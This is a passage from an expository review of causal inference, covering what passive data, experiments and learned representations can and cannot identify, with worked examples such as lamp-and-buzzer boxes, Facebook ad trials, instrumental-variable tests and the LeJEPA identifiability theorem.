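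The step from experiments to counterfactuals needs a subtler argument, because here there are exceptions, and one might hope to verify that a given system is one of them. Ibeling and Icard use a generous standard of verification. A hypothesis is *statistically verifiable* if there is a series of tests, on ever larger samples, that meets two conditions:

- When the hypothesis is false, the chance of wrongly accepting it never exceeds some fixed limit.
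- When the hypothesis is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

In this sense, it is possible to verify that a coin is biased but not that it is exactly fair, because a test that reliably accepts fair coins at a given sample size will also accept a coin with a small enough bias. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable only if, whenever it is true, it stays true under any small enough change in the probabilities. Mathematicians call a set with this property *open*.

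Ibeling and Icard proved that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a *meager* set, topology's counterpart to "almost none". In this setting, a meager set contains no nonempty open set, so arbitrarily close to any such case there are others in which experiments leave some counterfactual unsettled. For example, experiments settle every counterfactual about a buzzer that always copies the lamp, but not about one that fails once in a billion rounds, and no finite number of trials can rule out the second kind. The result holds even for an experimenter who can draw a sample from every conceivable experiment at every step. Therefore, no assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual inferences in general can be statistically verified, even by experiment.

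This limits what data can confirm, but an assumption can have other support. Someone who has seen the circuit diagram, for example, may have excellent reason to believe that the buzzer copies the lamp. How much a wrong assumption matters also varies. Assuming that the buzzer never fails leads to almost no error if it fails once in a billion rounds, but when patients' responses to a drug differ widely, a wrong assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether the drug killed someone.

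### Why a more powerful network does not help

A sufficiently large neural network can approximate any function, which suggests that one with enough data might find the true causal model by itself. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines this idea using *neural causal models*, which are structural causal models in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Variables that share a source of noise have a hidden common cause. The paper proves that for every structural causal model with finitely many possible values, some neural causal model matches all of its observational, interventional and counterfactual predictions.

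But training on passive data gives no reason to end up with that network rather than a rival. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which 37.5% of people on a high-vegetable diet have high blood pressure, compared with about 70% of everyone else. They built four networks that reproduce these figures exactly, then used each one to predict how common high blood pressure would be if everyone followed the diet.

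| Model | High blood pressure if everyone followed the diet |
|---|---|
| Network with no hidden common cause | 37.5% |
| Network in which blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% |
| Network built to give the highest possible answer | 64.8% |
| Network built to give the lowest possible answer | 21.1% |
| True model | 46.9% |

The highest and lowest answers equal the natural bounds from the previous section. A researcher who happened to train the first network would conclude that the diet protects people. One who trained the second would conclude that it has no effect, and one who trained the third would conclude that it does harm.

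Imposing a known causal graph can help, because the graph determines which variables each network receives as inputs and which networks share noise. In the example, the true graph has an arrow from diet to blood pressure and a hidden common cause of both. This rules out the second network but leaves the other three. If researchers also measure salt intake, diet affects blood pressure only through salt, and the hidden cause does not affect salt, the graph has the front-door pattern. Every network that has this graph and fits the new record gives the correct answer of 46.9%, even though its internal rules may differ from the true ones.

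Xia and colleagues proved in general that networks constrained by a causal graph can determine an effect from passive data exactly when older symbolic methods, such as do-calculus, can identify it from that graph. Their procedure for checking this trains two networks to fit the same data, one while making the effect as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. If the two networks agree on the size of the effect, it is identifiable. In simulations on eight small graphs, the gap between the two estimates gradually closed for the four graphs on which the effect was identifiable and stayed open for the other four.

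In the same simulations, the researchers trained an ordinary generative model, without a causal graph, on samples of a thousand to a million cases and took the correlations it learned as its estimate of the effect. As the samples grew, the model matched the observed frequencies more closely. But its estimate of the effect converged on the right value for only one of the four graphs tested, the one where observing the cause and forcing it happen to give the same probabilities. These results are about models trained only on passive records, not language models that have read reports of experiments.

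### When passive data are enough

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out causal inference from passive data only when no assumptions are made. As the previous section explained, it is enough to assume a causal graph from which do-calculus can derive the effect. Without a graph, knowing the order of events is enough if there are no hidden common causes and every relevant combination of values occurs in the record, because one can then adjust for everything that came before the cause.

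Assumptions about the shape of the rules can replace knowledge of the order. As Ibeling and Icard note, citing work by Shimizu and colleagues from 2006, passive data determine the whole model if three conditions hold:

- There are no hidden common causes.
- Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.
- The noise does not follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve.

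The theorem is about continuous quantities, but an example with dice shows why it works. Suppose the box has a dimmer. In each round, one die sets the lamp's brightness X, from 1 to 6, and the buzzer's loudness is Y = X + N, where N is the roll of a second die. An onlooker records X and Y without knowing which affects the other.

If the lamp affects the buzzer, subtracting the brightness from the loudness should leave noise that is unrelated to the brightness, and it does. At every brightness, the remainder is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. If the buzzer affects the lamp, subtracting the best straight-line prediction of brightness from the actual brightness should leave noise that is unrelated to the loudness. That prediction is half the loudness, so the remainder is X − Y/2. When the loudness is 2, both dice must have shown 1, so the remainder is 0. When the loudness is 7,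 the remainder can range from −2.5 to 2.5. The spread of the remainder depends on the loudness, which violates the assumption that noise is unrelated to the cause. So the lamp affects the buzzer, and making the lamp one step brighter makes the buzzer one step louder.

This method fails when X and N both follow the bell curve, because the remainder is then independent of the supposed cause in both directions and the record fits either equally well. With dice, the remainder in the wrong direction has a spread that changes with the loudness, which reveals the true direction. A purely linear method would miss this because that remainder is still uncorrelated with the loudness.

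Even in the favourable case, the conclusion depends heavily on there being no hidden common causes. Suppose the first die sets the lamp's brightness, and a hidden wire carries the same roll to the buzzer, which adds the second die to set its loudness. Brightness and loudness have exactly the same pattern as before, but turning up the lamp has no effect on the buzzer.

### How large the error is in practice

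How much this matters depends on how well researchers can measure the common causes. They can check by comparing an estimate from observational data with the result of a randomised trial of the same effect. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) did this in *Close Enough?* for 663 advertising experiments run on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment included about 7.3 million users, so chance affects the results much less than in most comparisons of this kind.

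Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, who could be shown the ad, or a control group, who could not. Comparing the two groups gave the experimental estimate. For the observational estimates, the researchers discarded the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ad with those who did not, as an advertiser would have to do after an ordinary campaign. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond.

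They used two methods. *Propensity score matching* predicts how likely each user is to see the ad and compares users with similar chances. *Double machine learning* also predicts the outcome, and combines the two predictions to reduce the bias from errors in either. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
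|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser relying on the better method would typically have thought that the ads increased purchases almost five times as much as they did. Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all. In about three-quarters of them, the double machine learning estimate differed from the trial's by a statistically significant amount. Its median error was 57 percentage points for late outcomes and more than 100 for the others. Some estimates were too low, so an advertiser could not correct them by scaling them all down.

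Both adjustment methods came closer to the trial result than a raw comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four cases out of five. They did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before, but the errors remained large in every kind of campaign studied. More accurate predictions of who would buy did not consistently come with more accurate estimates of the ad's effect.

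Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Facebook runs an auction for each ad space, and the result depends partly on how likely the user seems to respond at that moment. So the same things that make someone likely to buy also make them likely to see the ad. Platforms typically do not keep the details of each auction, so researchers cannot observe much of this common cause, even with data on 5,000 other characteristics.

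Advertising is an unusually hard case because the system that decides who sees an ad is designed to find people who are likely to respond. The error could be much smaller where the reasons people receive a treatment are mostly recorded, or are unrelated to the outcome. The experiments also came only from advertisers who chose to run them. But the study is strong evidence that a very large dataset and a flexible model are not enough by themselves.

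There is some evidence that recording the right data would help. Gordon and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a system for bidding in ad auctions and so had the details that platforms usually discard. With those details, Tunuguntla's observational method accurately recovered the effect found in a randomised trial.

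## Which causal assumptions can data refute, and which can no data check?

Gordon and colleagues could measure the bias in their advertising estimates only because they also had randomised trials. An advertiser without trials would have had to assume that the 5,000 recorded characteristics covered every common cause of seeing an ad and buying the product, and could not have refuted this assumption from the records. Other causal assumptions rule out some patterns in observational data, so data can refute them. Confirming one is harder, because a rival assumption usually fits the same data.

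### Refuting and confirming

An assumption can be refuted by data only if it has a testable implication, a pattern that must appear in the data if the assumption is true. Data can confirm the assumption only by ruling out every model in which it is false. If two models fit the data equally well and the assumption holds in only one of them, no amount of the same kind of data can confirm it.

One such pair, from Shahin and colleagues, is two hospitals, here called North and South. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of other patients die. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at North and 70% at South. The records contain a high-risk flag that is wrong 10% of the time, but not whether the patient has sepsis. A flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis at South (95%) than at North (79%), so a larger share of flagged patients die at South (77.3%) than at North (67.6%).

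In a rival model, the flag is always right, and North keeps a larger share of its septic patients alive than South does. This model predicts the same numbers of deaths and survivals as the original among flagged and unflagged patients at each hospital. But moving a patient with sepsis from North to South raises the risk of death by almost 10 percentage points in the rival model and does not change it in the original.

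Comparing the hospitals can still refute a combination of three assumptions: sepsis is equally deadly at both, flagged patients have the same mix of true conditions at both, and neither the flag nor the decision to order tests affects survival. If all three hold, flagged patients must die at the same rate at both hospitals. With about 340 flagged patients per hospital, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in death rates and so refuting the combination. They could not tell which assumption is false, even with more patients.

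Equal death rates would not confirm the assumptions either. The hospitals might treat two hidden kinds of patient differently, and the differences could cancel out among flagged patients. Shahin and colleagues accept that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so equal rates would still make it more plausible that sepsis is equally deadly at both hospitals.

The paper lists the assumptions behind such comparisons and whether hospital records can check them:

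| Assumption | Can the records check it? |
|---|---|
| Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and some chance of not being tested | Partly |
| The mix of patients differs between hospitals | Yes, if the flag is equally accurate everywhere |
| The same condition leads to the same outcome everywhere | No |
| The flag and the decision to test do not affect the outcome | No |
| Flagged patients have the same mix of conditions everywhere | No |
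| The flag loses information about the patient's condition | No |

Evidence from outside the records can help. Equal deadliness fits the figures only if the flag is wrong 10% of the time, so a separate study that found a clearly different error rate would count against it. Giving every patient two imperfect tests for sepsis would also show whether deadliness is equal, provided that the tests err independently and equally often at both hospitals. Nobody can check those conditions from the hospital records, but laboratories can study the tests' errors.

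### Independences implied by a causal graph

The most familiar testable implications of a causal graph come from its missing arrows. Suppose someone believes that the lamp trips the photocell, that the photocell triggers the buzzer, and that there are no hidden common causes. This graph has no arrow from lamp to buzzer, so among rounds in which the photocell fired, the buzzer should sound equally often whether the lamp was on or off. In the log used earlier for the front-door formula, it sounded in 85% of such rounds with the lamp on and 65% with the lamp off, which refutes the graph. If the two figures had been equal, the data would have been consistent with this graph, but also with the reversed chain described earlier.

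Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, points out that passive data can never refute a *complete* graph, in which an arrow connects every pair of variables. The graph of voltage, lamp and buzzer used for back-door adjustment was complete. The front-door graph omits the arrow from lamp to buzzer, but it is also compatible with every possible log of its three variables. The hidden cause helps determine whether the lamp comes on, so it can transmit that information directly to the buzzer and account for any dependence between lamp and buzzer that does not run through the photocell. Both graphs gave exact answers, but they relied on assumptions that the logs could not have refuted.

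### The instrumental inequality

Hidden common causes can explain many patterns in data, but not all. An *instrument* is a variable that influences the cause under study, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden common cause with the outcome. Suppose a trial randomly sends each patient one of two letters, and patients then decide whether to take a drug. The letter (Z) is an instrument for the effect of the drug (X) on recovery (Y) if it affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug. Researchers can then use the letters to estimate or bound the drug's effect, even if the patients who choose the drug differ from those who refuse it. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) reports that about 30% of applied microeconomics working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research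 mention this method.

Pearl proved that data from a valid instrument must satisfy the *instrumental inequality*. When the variables take separate values rather than varying continuously, the following holds for each value x of the cause:

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

For each outcome y, we find the letter that makes x and y together most probable, then add up these maximum probabilities.

Suppose that 70% of patients who receive letter 0 take the drug and recover (P(X=1, Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.7), while 60% of those who receive letter 1 take the drug and do not recover (P(X=1, Y=0 | Z=1) = 0.6). Then at least 70% of letter 0's recipients would recover if they took the drug. If the letters are assigned at random and affect recovery only through the drug, the same must be true of letter 1's recipients, so at most 30% of them could take the drug and fail to recover. The observed 60% exceeds that limit,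 and the two probabilities sum to 1.3 rather than at most 1, so the letter is not a valid instrument.

According to Pearl, what a violation means depends on what else is known. If the letters were assigned at random, they must affect recovery in some other way, perhaps by frightening patients. If they cannot affect recovery in any other way, the two groups must have differed from the start.

Passing the test is much less informative. If every patient obeys the letter, as a trial's organisers usually hope, nobody who receives letter 0 takes the drug, and the inequality holds automatically. The test would then fail to detect a frightening letter. *Instrumentality Tests Revisited* (Bonet, 2001) showed that no test of this kind exists when the cause is continuous, such as a dose that can take any value. Among patients with the same hidden traits, the exact dose can reveal which letter each patient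 received, so any direct effect of the letter can look like an effect of the dose.

Some invalid instruments also pass the inequality although the data rule them out. One of Bonet's examples amounts to a trial with three letters:

| Letter | Half of the patients | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the drug and recover | Refuse it and recover |
| 2 | Take the drug and do not recover | Refuse it and recover |
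| 3 | Take the drug and recover | Refuse it and do not recover |

The sum is exactly 1 both for taking the drug and for refusing it, so the letters pass the test. But they cannot be a valid instrument. If they were, the results for letters 1 and 2 would imply that exactly half of all patients would recover with the drug. Everyone recovers after letter 1, so the patients who refuse the drug then must be the half who would not recover with it, and they recover without it. The results for letters 1 and 3 would likewise imply that exactly half would recover without the drug. So each patient would recover either with the drug or without it, but not both. After letter 2, patients who take the drug do not recover and patients who refuse it do, so all patients would have to be the kind who recover only without it, yet only half are.

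An extra assumption can make a stronger test possible. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. If winning never made anyone less likely to enrol, the share of people who enrolled and saw a doctor more than twice in six months must be at least as high among winners as among losers. The difference between the two shares is the proportion of people who enrolled because they won and then made that many visits, which cannot be negative. But a violation could also mean that winning discouraged some people from enrolling. *On the falsification of instrumental variable models for heterogeneous treatment effects* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish this from a direct effect of the instrument, which here is winning the lottery.

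Słoczyński and colleagues ran such tests on three real applications and found a clear violation in one of them. They warn that passing the tests is never evidence that an instrument is valid, even with a large dataset.

*A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) warns against the simpler check of looking for a correlation between instrument and outcome among people with the same value of the cause. Even a valid instrument can show such a correlation. If letter 1 urges patients to take the drug and letter 0 does not, those who take it after letter 0 may be unusually careful about their health, and may therefore recover more often than those who take it after letter 1.

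### Tests with three possible answers

When a statistical test fails to reject a causal hypothesis, the sample may have been too small, or the data may fit both the hypothesis and its opposite. More data would solve only the first problem.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, propose tests that answer "yes", "no" or "unidentifiable". One of their applications asks whether a treatment would succeed in at least a share c of cases if everyone received it. The natural bounds described earlier determine the correct answer:

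- "Yes" if P(X=1, Y=1) is at least c.
- "No" if P(X=1, Y=0) is more than 1 − c.
- "Unidentifiable" otherwise.

For the lamp and buzzer, the passive record shows only that forcing the lamp on would produce a sound in between 40% and 90% of rounds. We can therefore conclude that it would do so in at least 30% of rounds, and that it would not do so in at least 95%. Whether it would do so in at least 60% is unidentifiable, and a longer passive record would not change that.

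Real samples are finite, so the researchers combine two ordinary tests. Their procedure returns "no" if P(X=1, Y=0) is significantly above 1 − c. Otherwise, it returns "unidentifiable" if P(X=1, Y=1) is significantly below c, and "yes" if not. They prove that some combination of two ordinary tests like this can control the same kinds of error as any three-outcome test.

This procedure's weakness is that it returns "yes" unless a test finds a significant difference. Suppose an onlooker watches the box for only ten rounds, and the lamp and buzzer are both on in four rounds and the lamp alone is on in one. For a threshold of 60%, neither test finds a significant difference, so the procedure returns "yes" although the correct answer is "unidentifiable". If a false "yes" would be harmful, a safer rule is to require significant evidence that P(X=1, Y=1) is above the threshold.

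Passing a test of the instrumental inequality does not show that the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause. Bhadane and colleagues applied a three-outcome test of the inequality to graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, with the applicant's sex as the instrument, the choice of department as the cause and admission as the outcome. The data clearly satisfied the inequality, so they are compatible with sex having affected admission only through the choice of department. But the departments might also have discriminated directly in a way that did not violate the inequality.

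### Using a trial to detect hidden confounding

Researchers can test the assumption of no hidden confounding in observational data if they also have a randomised trial of the same treatment. In *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, Liu and Xie (2025) estimate the treatment's effect separately from the trial and from the observational data, adjusting the observational estimate for the recorded characteristics. They then resample both datasets to see how much the gap between the estimates varies by chance, and reject the assumption if the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

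They tried this on data from a 1980s Tennessee trial that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. They used 200 pupils as the trial and turned the rest into an artificial observational dataset by removing some pupils so that school location was related to both class size and test scores. The table shows the estimated benefit of a small class, in test points.

| | Trial | Observational data |
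|---|---|---|
| School location recorded | 25.38 | 29.64 |
| School location hidden | 24.65 | 41.39 |

As the researchers had hoped, the test detected a significant gap only when location was hidden. But it may have missed a real bias when location was visible. In urban and suburban schools, the researchers had dropped the lower-scoring half of the pupils in small classes, and in the other schools they had dropped the higher-scoring half of those in regular classes. This should exaggerate the benefit of small classes even among schools in the same kind of location.

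The trial's size limits what the test can detect, however large the observational dataset is. The test also compares averages, so biases in opposite directions could cancel out. A significant gap can have causes other than hidden confounding, such as adjusting for a variable that the treatment itself affects, or a real difference in the treatment's effect between the two populations. Liu and Xie say a non-significant result suggests there may be no hidden confounding, but such a result from a small trial is weak evidence.

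A valid instrument can sometimes take the place of a trial. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) describes a test that can give evidence of hidden confounding if the instrument is valid. Passing the test does not show that there is no hidden confounding.

### How more data can support a false conclusion

Ramos (2026), in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, considers a dataset that omits the true cause of an outcome. The missing cause affects many recorded variables, called proxies, none of which affects the outcome. Researchers test each recorded variable and, assuming no hidden confounding, interpret every significant association as a causal effect. As the sample grows, the probability that they mistake a proxy for a cause approaches 1.

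For example, suppose an outcome occurs in 52% of people who have some proxy and 50% of people who don't. With 100 people in each group, a standard test would find a significant difference about 6% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, it would find one about 80% of the time, and with 100,000, almost always.

The proof is short, because a good test will eventually detect any real association, and these researchers interpret every association as causal. The result is useful mainly for showing which safeguards fail. Replication won't expose the error, because the association is real and will probably appear again. Correcting for the number of tests won't help, because the association didn't arise by chance. Recording more variables helps if they include the true cause, but otherwise it may only add more proxies.

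### What experiments cannot settle

Randomised trials can test claims about average effects, but not most claims about what would have happened to a particular person. In the earlier example, where half of the patients in each arm recover, the drug might do nothing for anyone, or it might save half of the patients and kill the other half. The share who recover only because of the treatment can be anything from 0 to 50%, as long as an equal share recovers only without it. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

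If 60% of patients recover with the treatment and 40% without it, the share who recover only because of it is between 20% and 60%, and the share it harms is between 0 and 40%. Assuming that the treatment harms nobody puts the first share at exactly 20%. A trial can refute that assumption by finding a group of patients, such as women over 60, who recover less often with the treatment. But even if the treatment improved the recovery rate in every group, it could harm some individuals within each group.

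De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives an example with a continuous outcome. In an imaginary trial, average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Alice received a dose of 4, and her health was only 5. How healthy would she have been with a dose of 6? De Lara's equations for three models give different answers:

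| How a patient's results at the two doses are related | Alice's health at a dose of 6 |
|---|---|
| Patients keep their rank | 6.9 |
| Patients' ranks are reversed | 12.6 |
| The results are partly correlated | 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 |

All three models predict the same results for every possible trial of the doses. Many researchers use models that add random noise to a function of the dose, and such models always keep patients' ranks the same. A researcher who chooses such a model for convenience therefore also chooses an answer about Alice, perhaps without noticing.

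De Lara notes that the statistician Philip Dawid called such untestable claims "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to do without them. De Lara would keep them because common definitions of harm and of fairness to individuals depend on them. But he wants analysts to state this choice separately from the assumptions that experiments can test.

The same problem affects world models for robots. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves this with two models of a robot that can take either of two actions. In both models, the outcome of each action follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first model, both actions would always lead to the same outcome in the same situation. In the second, they would lead to opposite outcomes, such as +1 and −1. Trying the actions, however often, gives the same results in both models, and the average effect of switching is zero. But if higher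 outcomes are better, switching never does harm in the first model and does harm half the time in the second.

Choosing the plan with the best average result does not require knowing which model is right. But Yang and colleagues propose a planner that rejects a change of plan if the change is too likely to make the result worse in the same physical situation. The robot's experience does not determine this probability of harm, so the planner estimates it by simulation. It estimates the objects' masses and the friction from what has happened so far, then simulates many random disturbances, each time comparing the two plans under the same masses, friction and disturbance. This is reasonable to the extent that the robot can infer the masses and friction from its observations. For any remaining variation, the probability of harm depends on the model's assumption about how the same disturbance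 would act under a different action.

The paper describes experiments to evaluate the method but reports no results. The experiments would copy a state in a simulator and run a different action from it with the same random numbers. Researchers could then observe counterfactuals about the simulator, just as they can for a neural network by rerunning it on the same input with one activation changed. They could not do this for the physical world, because nobody can push the same block in two directions from exactly the same starting point.

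## When does a learned representation recover the real causal variables?

In the examples so far, someone had already chosen and measured the variables. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, and anything its actions might change, such as the position of a block, affects thousands of pixels at once. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover the underlying causal variables, and the graph that connects them, from such raw data. It treats the data as the output of a *mixing function*, an unknown process that turns the variables into images or sensor readings. An *encoder*, usually a neural network, turns each image or reading into a short list of numbers, in the hope that each number will track one causal variable.

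### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose a lantern has a red bulb and a blue bulb, each with its own knob. A machine repeatedly sets both knobs at random, and a camera photographs the result. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the red and blue settings, measured from their averages, and suppose that they are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

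B = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and C = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

B is the overall brightness and C is the colour, on a scale from red to blue. They too are independent and standard Gaussian, so another lantern, with one knob for brightness and one for colour, would produce exactly the same distribution of photographs. No number of photographs could show which lantern the camera was facing, but turning a knob would, because the red knob changes only the red light, while the brightness knob changes both red and blue.

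The same problem arises with non-Gaussian variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any two or more independent continuous variables can be replaced by infinitely many alternative sets that have the same distribution, even though every new variable depends on every old one. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each variable until it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The images are consistent with both the original variables and the alternatives, so an encoder that perfectly separates the variables in one set mixes together those in another.

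Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained a similar result in 1999 for the problem of separating independent signals that an unknown nonlinear process has mixed. If the mixing is linear, the signals can be separated when they are not Gaussian. If the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, non-Gaussianity is no longer enough to separate them.

These theorems cover arbitrary data, but real images have structure that might favour the right answer. Locatello and colleagues tested whether it does by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables. Later work has therefore mostly added information from interventions, several views of the same scene, or sequences over time.

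### Interventions on the hidden variables

Suppose a technician makes the red knob's random settings vary twice as widely, raising the variance of Z₁ from 1 to 4. The blue light varies as before, but the variances of brightness and colour both rise to 2.5, and the two become correlated, at −0.6. Tampering with a brightness knob alone could not cause that, so we can rule out the lantern with brightness and colour knobs by comparing photographs from before and after the change.

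Another account also fits both sets of photographs. In it, the variables are the red light Z₁ and the total light T = Z₁ + Z₂, and red affects the total. To rule it out, the technician has to alter the blue knob too. Under this account, that is an intervention on T, and a complete intervention would stop red from affecting T. But in the new photographs, T still rises with red. If the technician's interventions might only have added jitter, without cutting any variable off from its causes, the new photographs would not rule this account out.

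Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It has four main assumptions:

- The images are an exact, smooth function of the hidden variables, and different values always give different images.
- Each hidden variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise.
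- Each intervention targets one variable, cuts it off from its usual causes and gives it a new random distribution.
- At least one intervention targets each variable.

Under these conditions, the images determine the variables and the causal graph, except for the variables' order and scale. Researchers need to know which images came from the undisturbed system, but not which variable each intervention targeted. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless. The encoder might list blue before red, or measure red in unfamiliar units, possibly with the sign reversed.

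The paper also shows what happens when an assumption fails. If the interventions change how a variable depends on its causes without cutting it off from them completely, the images determine which variables are upstream of which others, but not the full graph. If the interventions change only the noise, every causal graph is compatible with the images. The variable must also still vary randomly under the intervention, because with a nonlinear mixing function, holding it at one fixed value is not enough to recover the variables even up to linear combinations.

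Identifiability also does not guarantee that training will find the true variables. Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish undisturbed images from images taken after an intervention, a technique called *contrastive learning*. They scored it by matching each recovered variable with a true one and averaging the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. On simulated pictures of two, five or ten balls, the method scored between 0.87 and 0.94. It scored only 0.05 in another simulation, where the interventions changed the variables' variances but not their means. The variables were still identifiable there, but the training procedure often failed to find the best fit.

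### Several views of the same scene

Interventions on hidden variables are often impractical, but it may be possible to measure the same state in several ways. A patient might have an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test on the same day, each reflecting only some aspects of the patient's health. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains one encoder for each type of measurement, or view. The training rewards the encoders for giving similar codes to views of the same state and for spreading the codes of different states widely.

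Their theorem allows the hidden variables to affect one another in any way, as long as their joint distribution is smooth and covers the whole range of possible values. Each view must be a smooth, reversible function of some of the variables. In the simplest version, the researchers must also know how many variables the views share. The encoders then recover the block of shared variables up to a smooth, reversible transformation.

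For the lantern, a camera might detect both bulbs while a sensor detects only the red one. The shared block is then the red light alone. If both devices detect both bulbs, the shared block contains red and blue, and an encoder that stores brightness and colour instead also satisfies the theorem. To isolate a single variable, researchers need views that share only that variable. The theorem generally does not identify variables that only one view reflects, and it does not recover the arrows between variables.

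Even a block with a single variable is recovered only on an unknown scale, and whether that matters depends on the variable's role. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that an unknown scale is good enough for a confounder. For example, comparing rounds at the same supply voltage works equally well if the meter shows the square of the voltage. An unknown scale is not good enough for an outcome. Suppose every untreated patient has a health score of 4, while treated patients score 0 or 9 with equal probability. The treatment raises the average from 4 to 4.5, but an encoder that stores the square root of the score would show a fall from 2 to 1.5, making the treatment appear harmful.

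### Time series

A video adds information because each state depends on the one before. *CITRIS* (2022) is a method for sequences that include interventions. It assumes that each variable depends only on the state one step earlier, that the rules never change, and that no variable affects another within a single step. It also needs a record of which variables an intervention targeted at each step.

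*CITRIS* allows a causal variable to have several components, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a ball. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of the field, the CITRIS theorem guarantees recovery only of the part of each variable that responds to the interventions. If the interventions only push the ball sideways, the guarantee does not cover its height. For every pair of variables, some interventions must also target one without the other, because the method cannot separate variables that always change together.

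A later method, BISCUIT, does not need the record of targets. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) describes its assumptions: an action either affects a given variable at a given moment or does not, each variable has its own pattern of being affected, and these patterns vary over time. Gkountouras and colleagues combined BISCUIT with a language model that plans actions in simulated environments. They still needed a small number of labelled examples to connect the recovered numbers with words, because theorems of this kind do not provide the variables' names.

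### The LeJEPA theorem

Many world models train on pairs of related images, such as nearby frames of a video, without any record of interventions. LeJEPA, a method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, trains an encoder to give the two images in a pair similar codes. It also pushes the distribution of codes across the dataset towards a standard Gaussian, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code.

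Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this recovers the state of the world. Their main theorem assumes that the hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians, and that each one changes between the two images according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. If the code also has as many numbers as there are hidden variables, the best possible encoder outputs the true variables exactly, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof checker Lean verified this and the paper's other theorems.

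The reason is that a curved distortion of a variable is harder to predict than the variable itself. With ρ = 0.9, a variable and its later value have a correlation of 0.9. For a purely quadratic function of the variable, the correlation drops to 0.9² = 0.81, and for a purely cubic one, to about 0.73. Training rewards agreement between the two images, which any curved distortion reduces and a rotation leaves unchanged.

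The theorem therefore leaves one ambiguity, the one between the two lanterns. An encoder that stores brightness and colour is as good as one that stores red and blue, so changing one number in the code need not correspond to changing one real variable. The same caution applies when researchers use such theorems to interpret the activations of language models. Klindt and colleagues prove, however, that a planner finds the same best plan in either set of coordinates if its costs depend only on quantities that rotation preserves, such as the distance to a goal. Rotation does not preserve the amount of red light, so to enforce a limit on it, somebody would first have to find out which direction in the code represents red.

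The assumptions are also strict, because they require the variables to evolve independently, which leaves no causal effects among them to discover. A second theorem shows that, for independent variables with unchanging dynamics and additive noise, this guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution. A third theorem limits how far the code can be from a rotation of the true variables when the training goals are only nearly met.

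In an experiment with a simulated two-jointed robot arm, the choice of data strongly affected how well the learned code recovered the true joint angles. When the researchers drew the angles from Gaussian distributions, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the code. When the images came from the arm's movements under a trained controller, it never explained more than 50%. The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases, but the controller moved the arm through only some positions, and the two joint angles changed at different rates. The controller's data broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most. Robotics data usually come from recordings of purposeful behaviour, so they may have the same problem.

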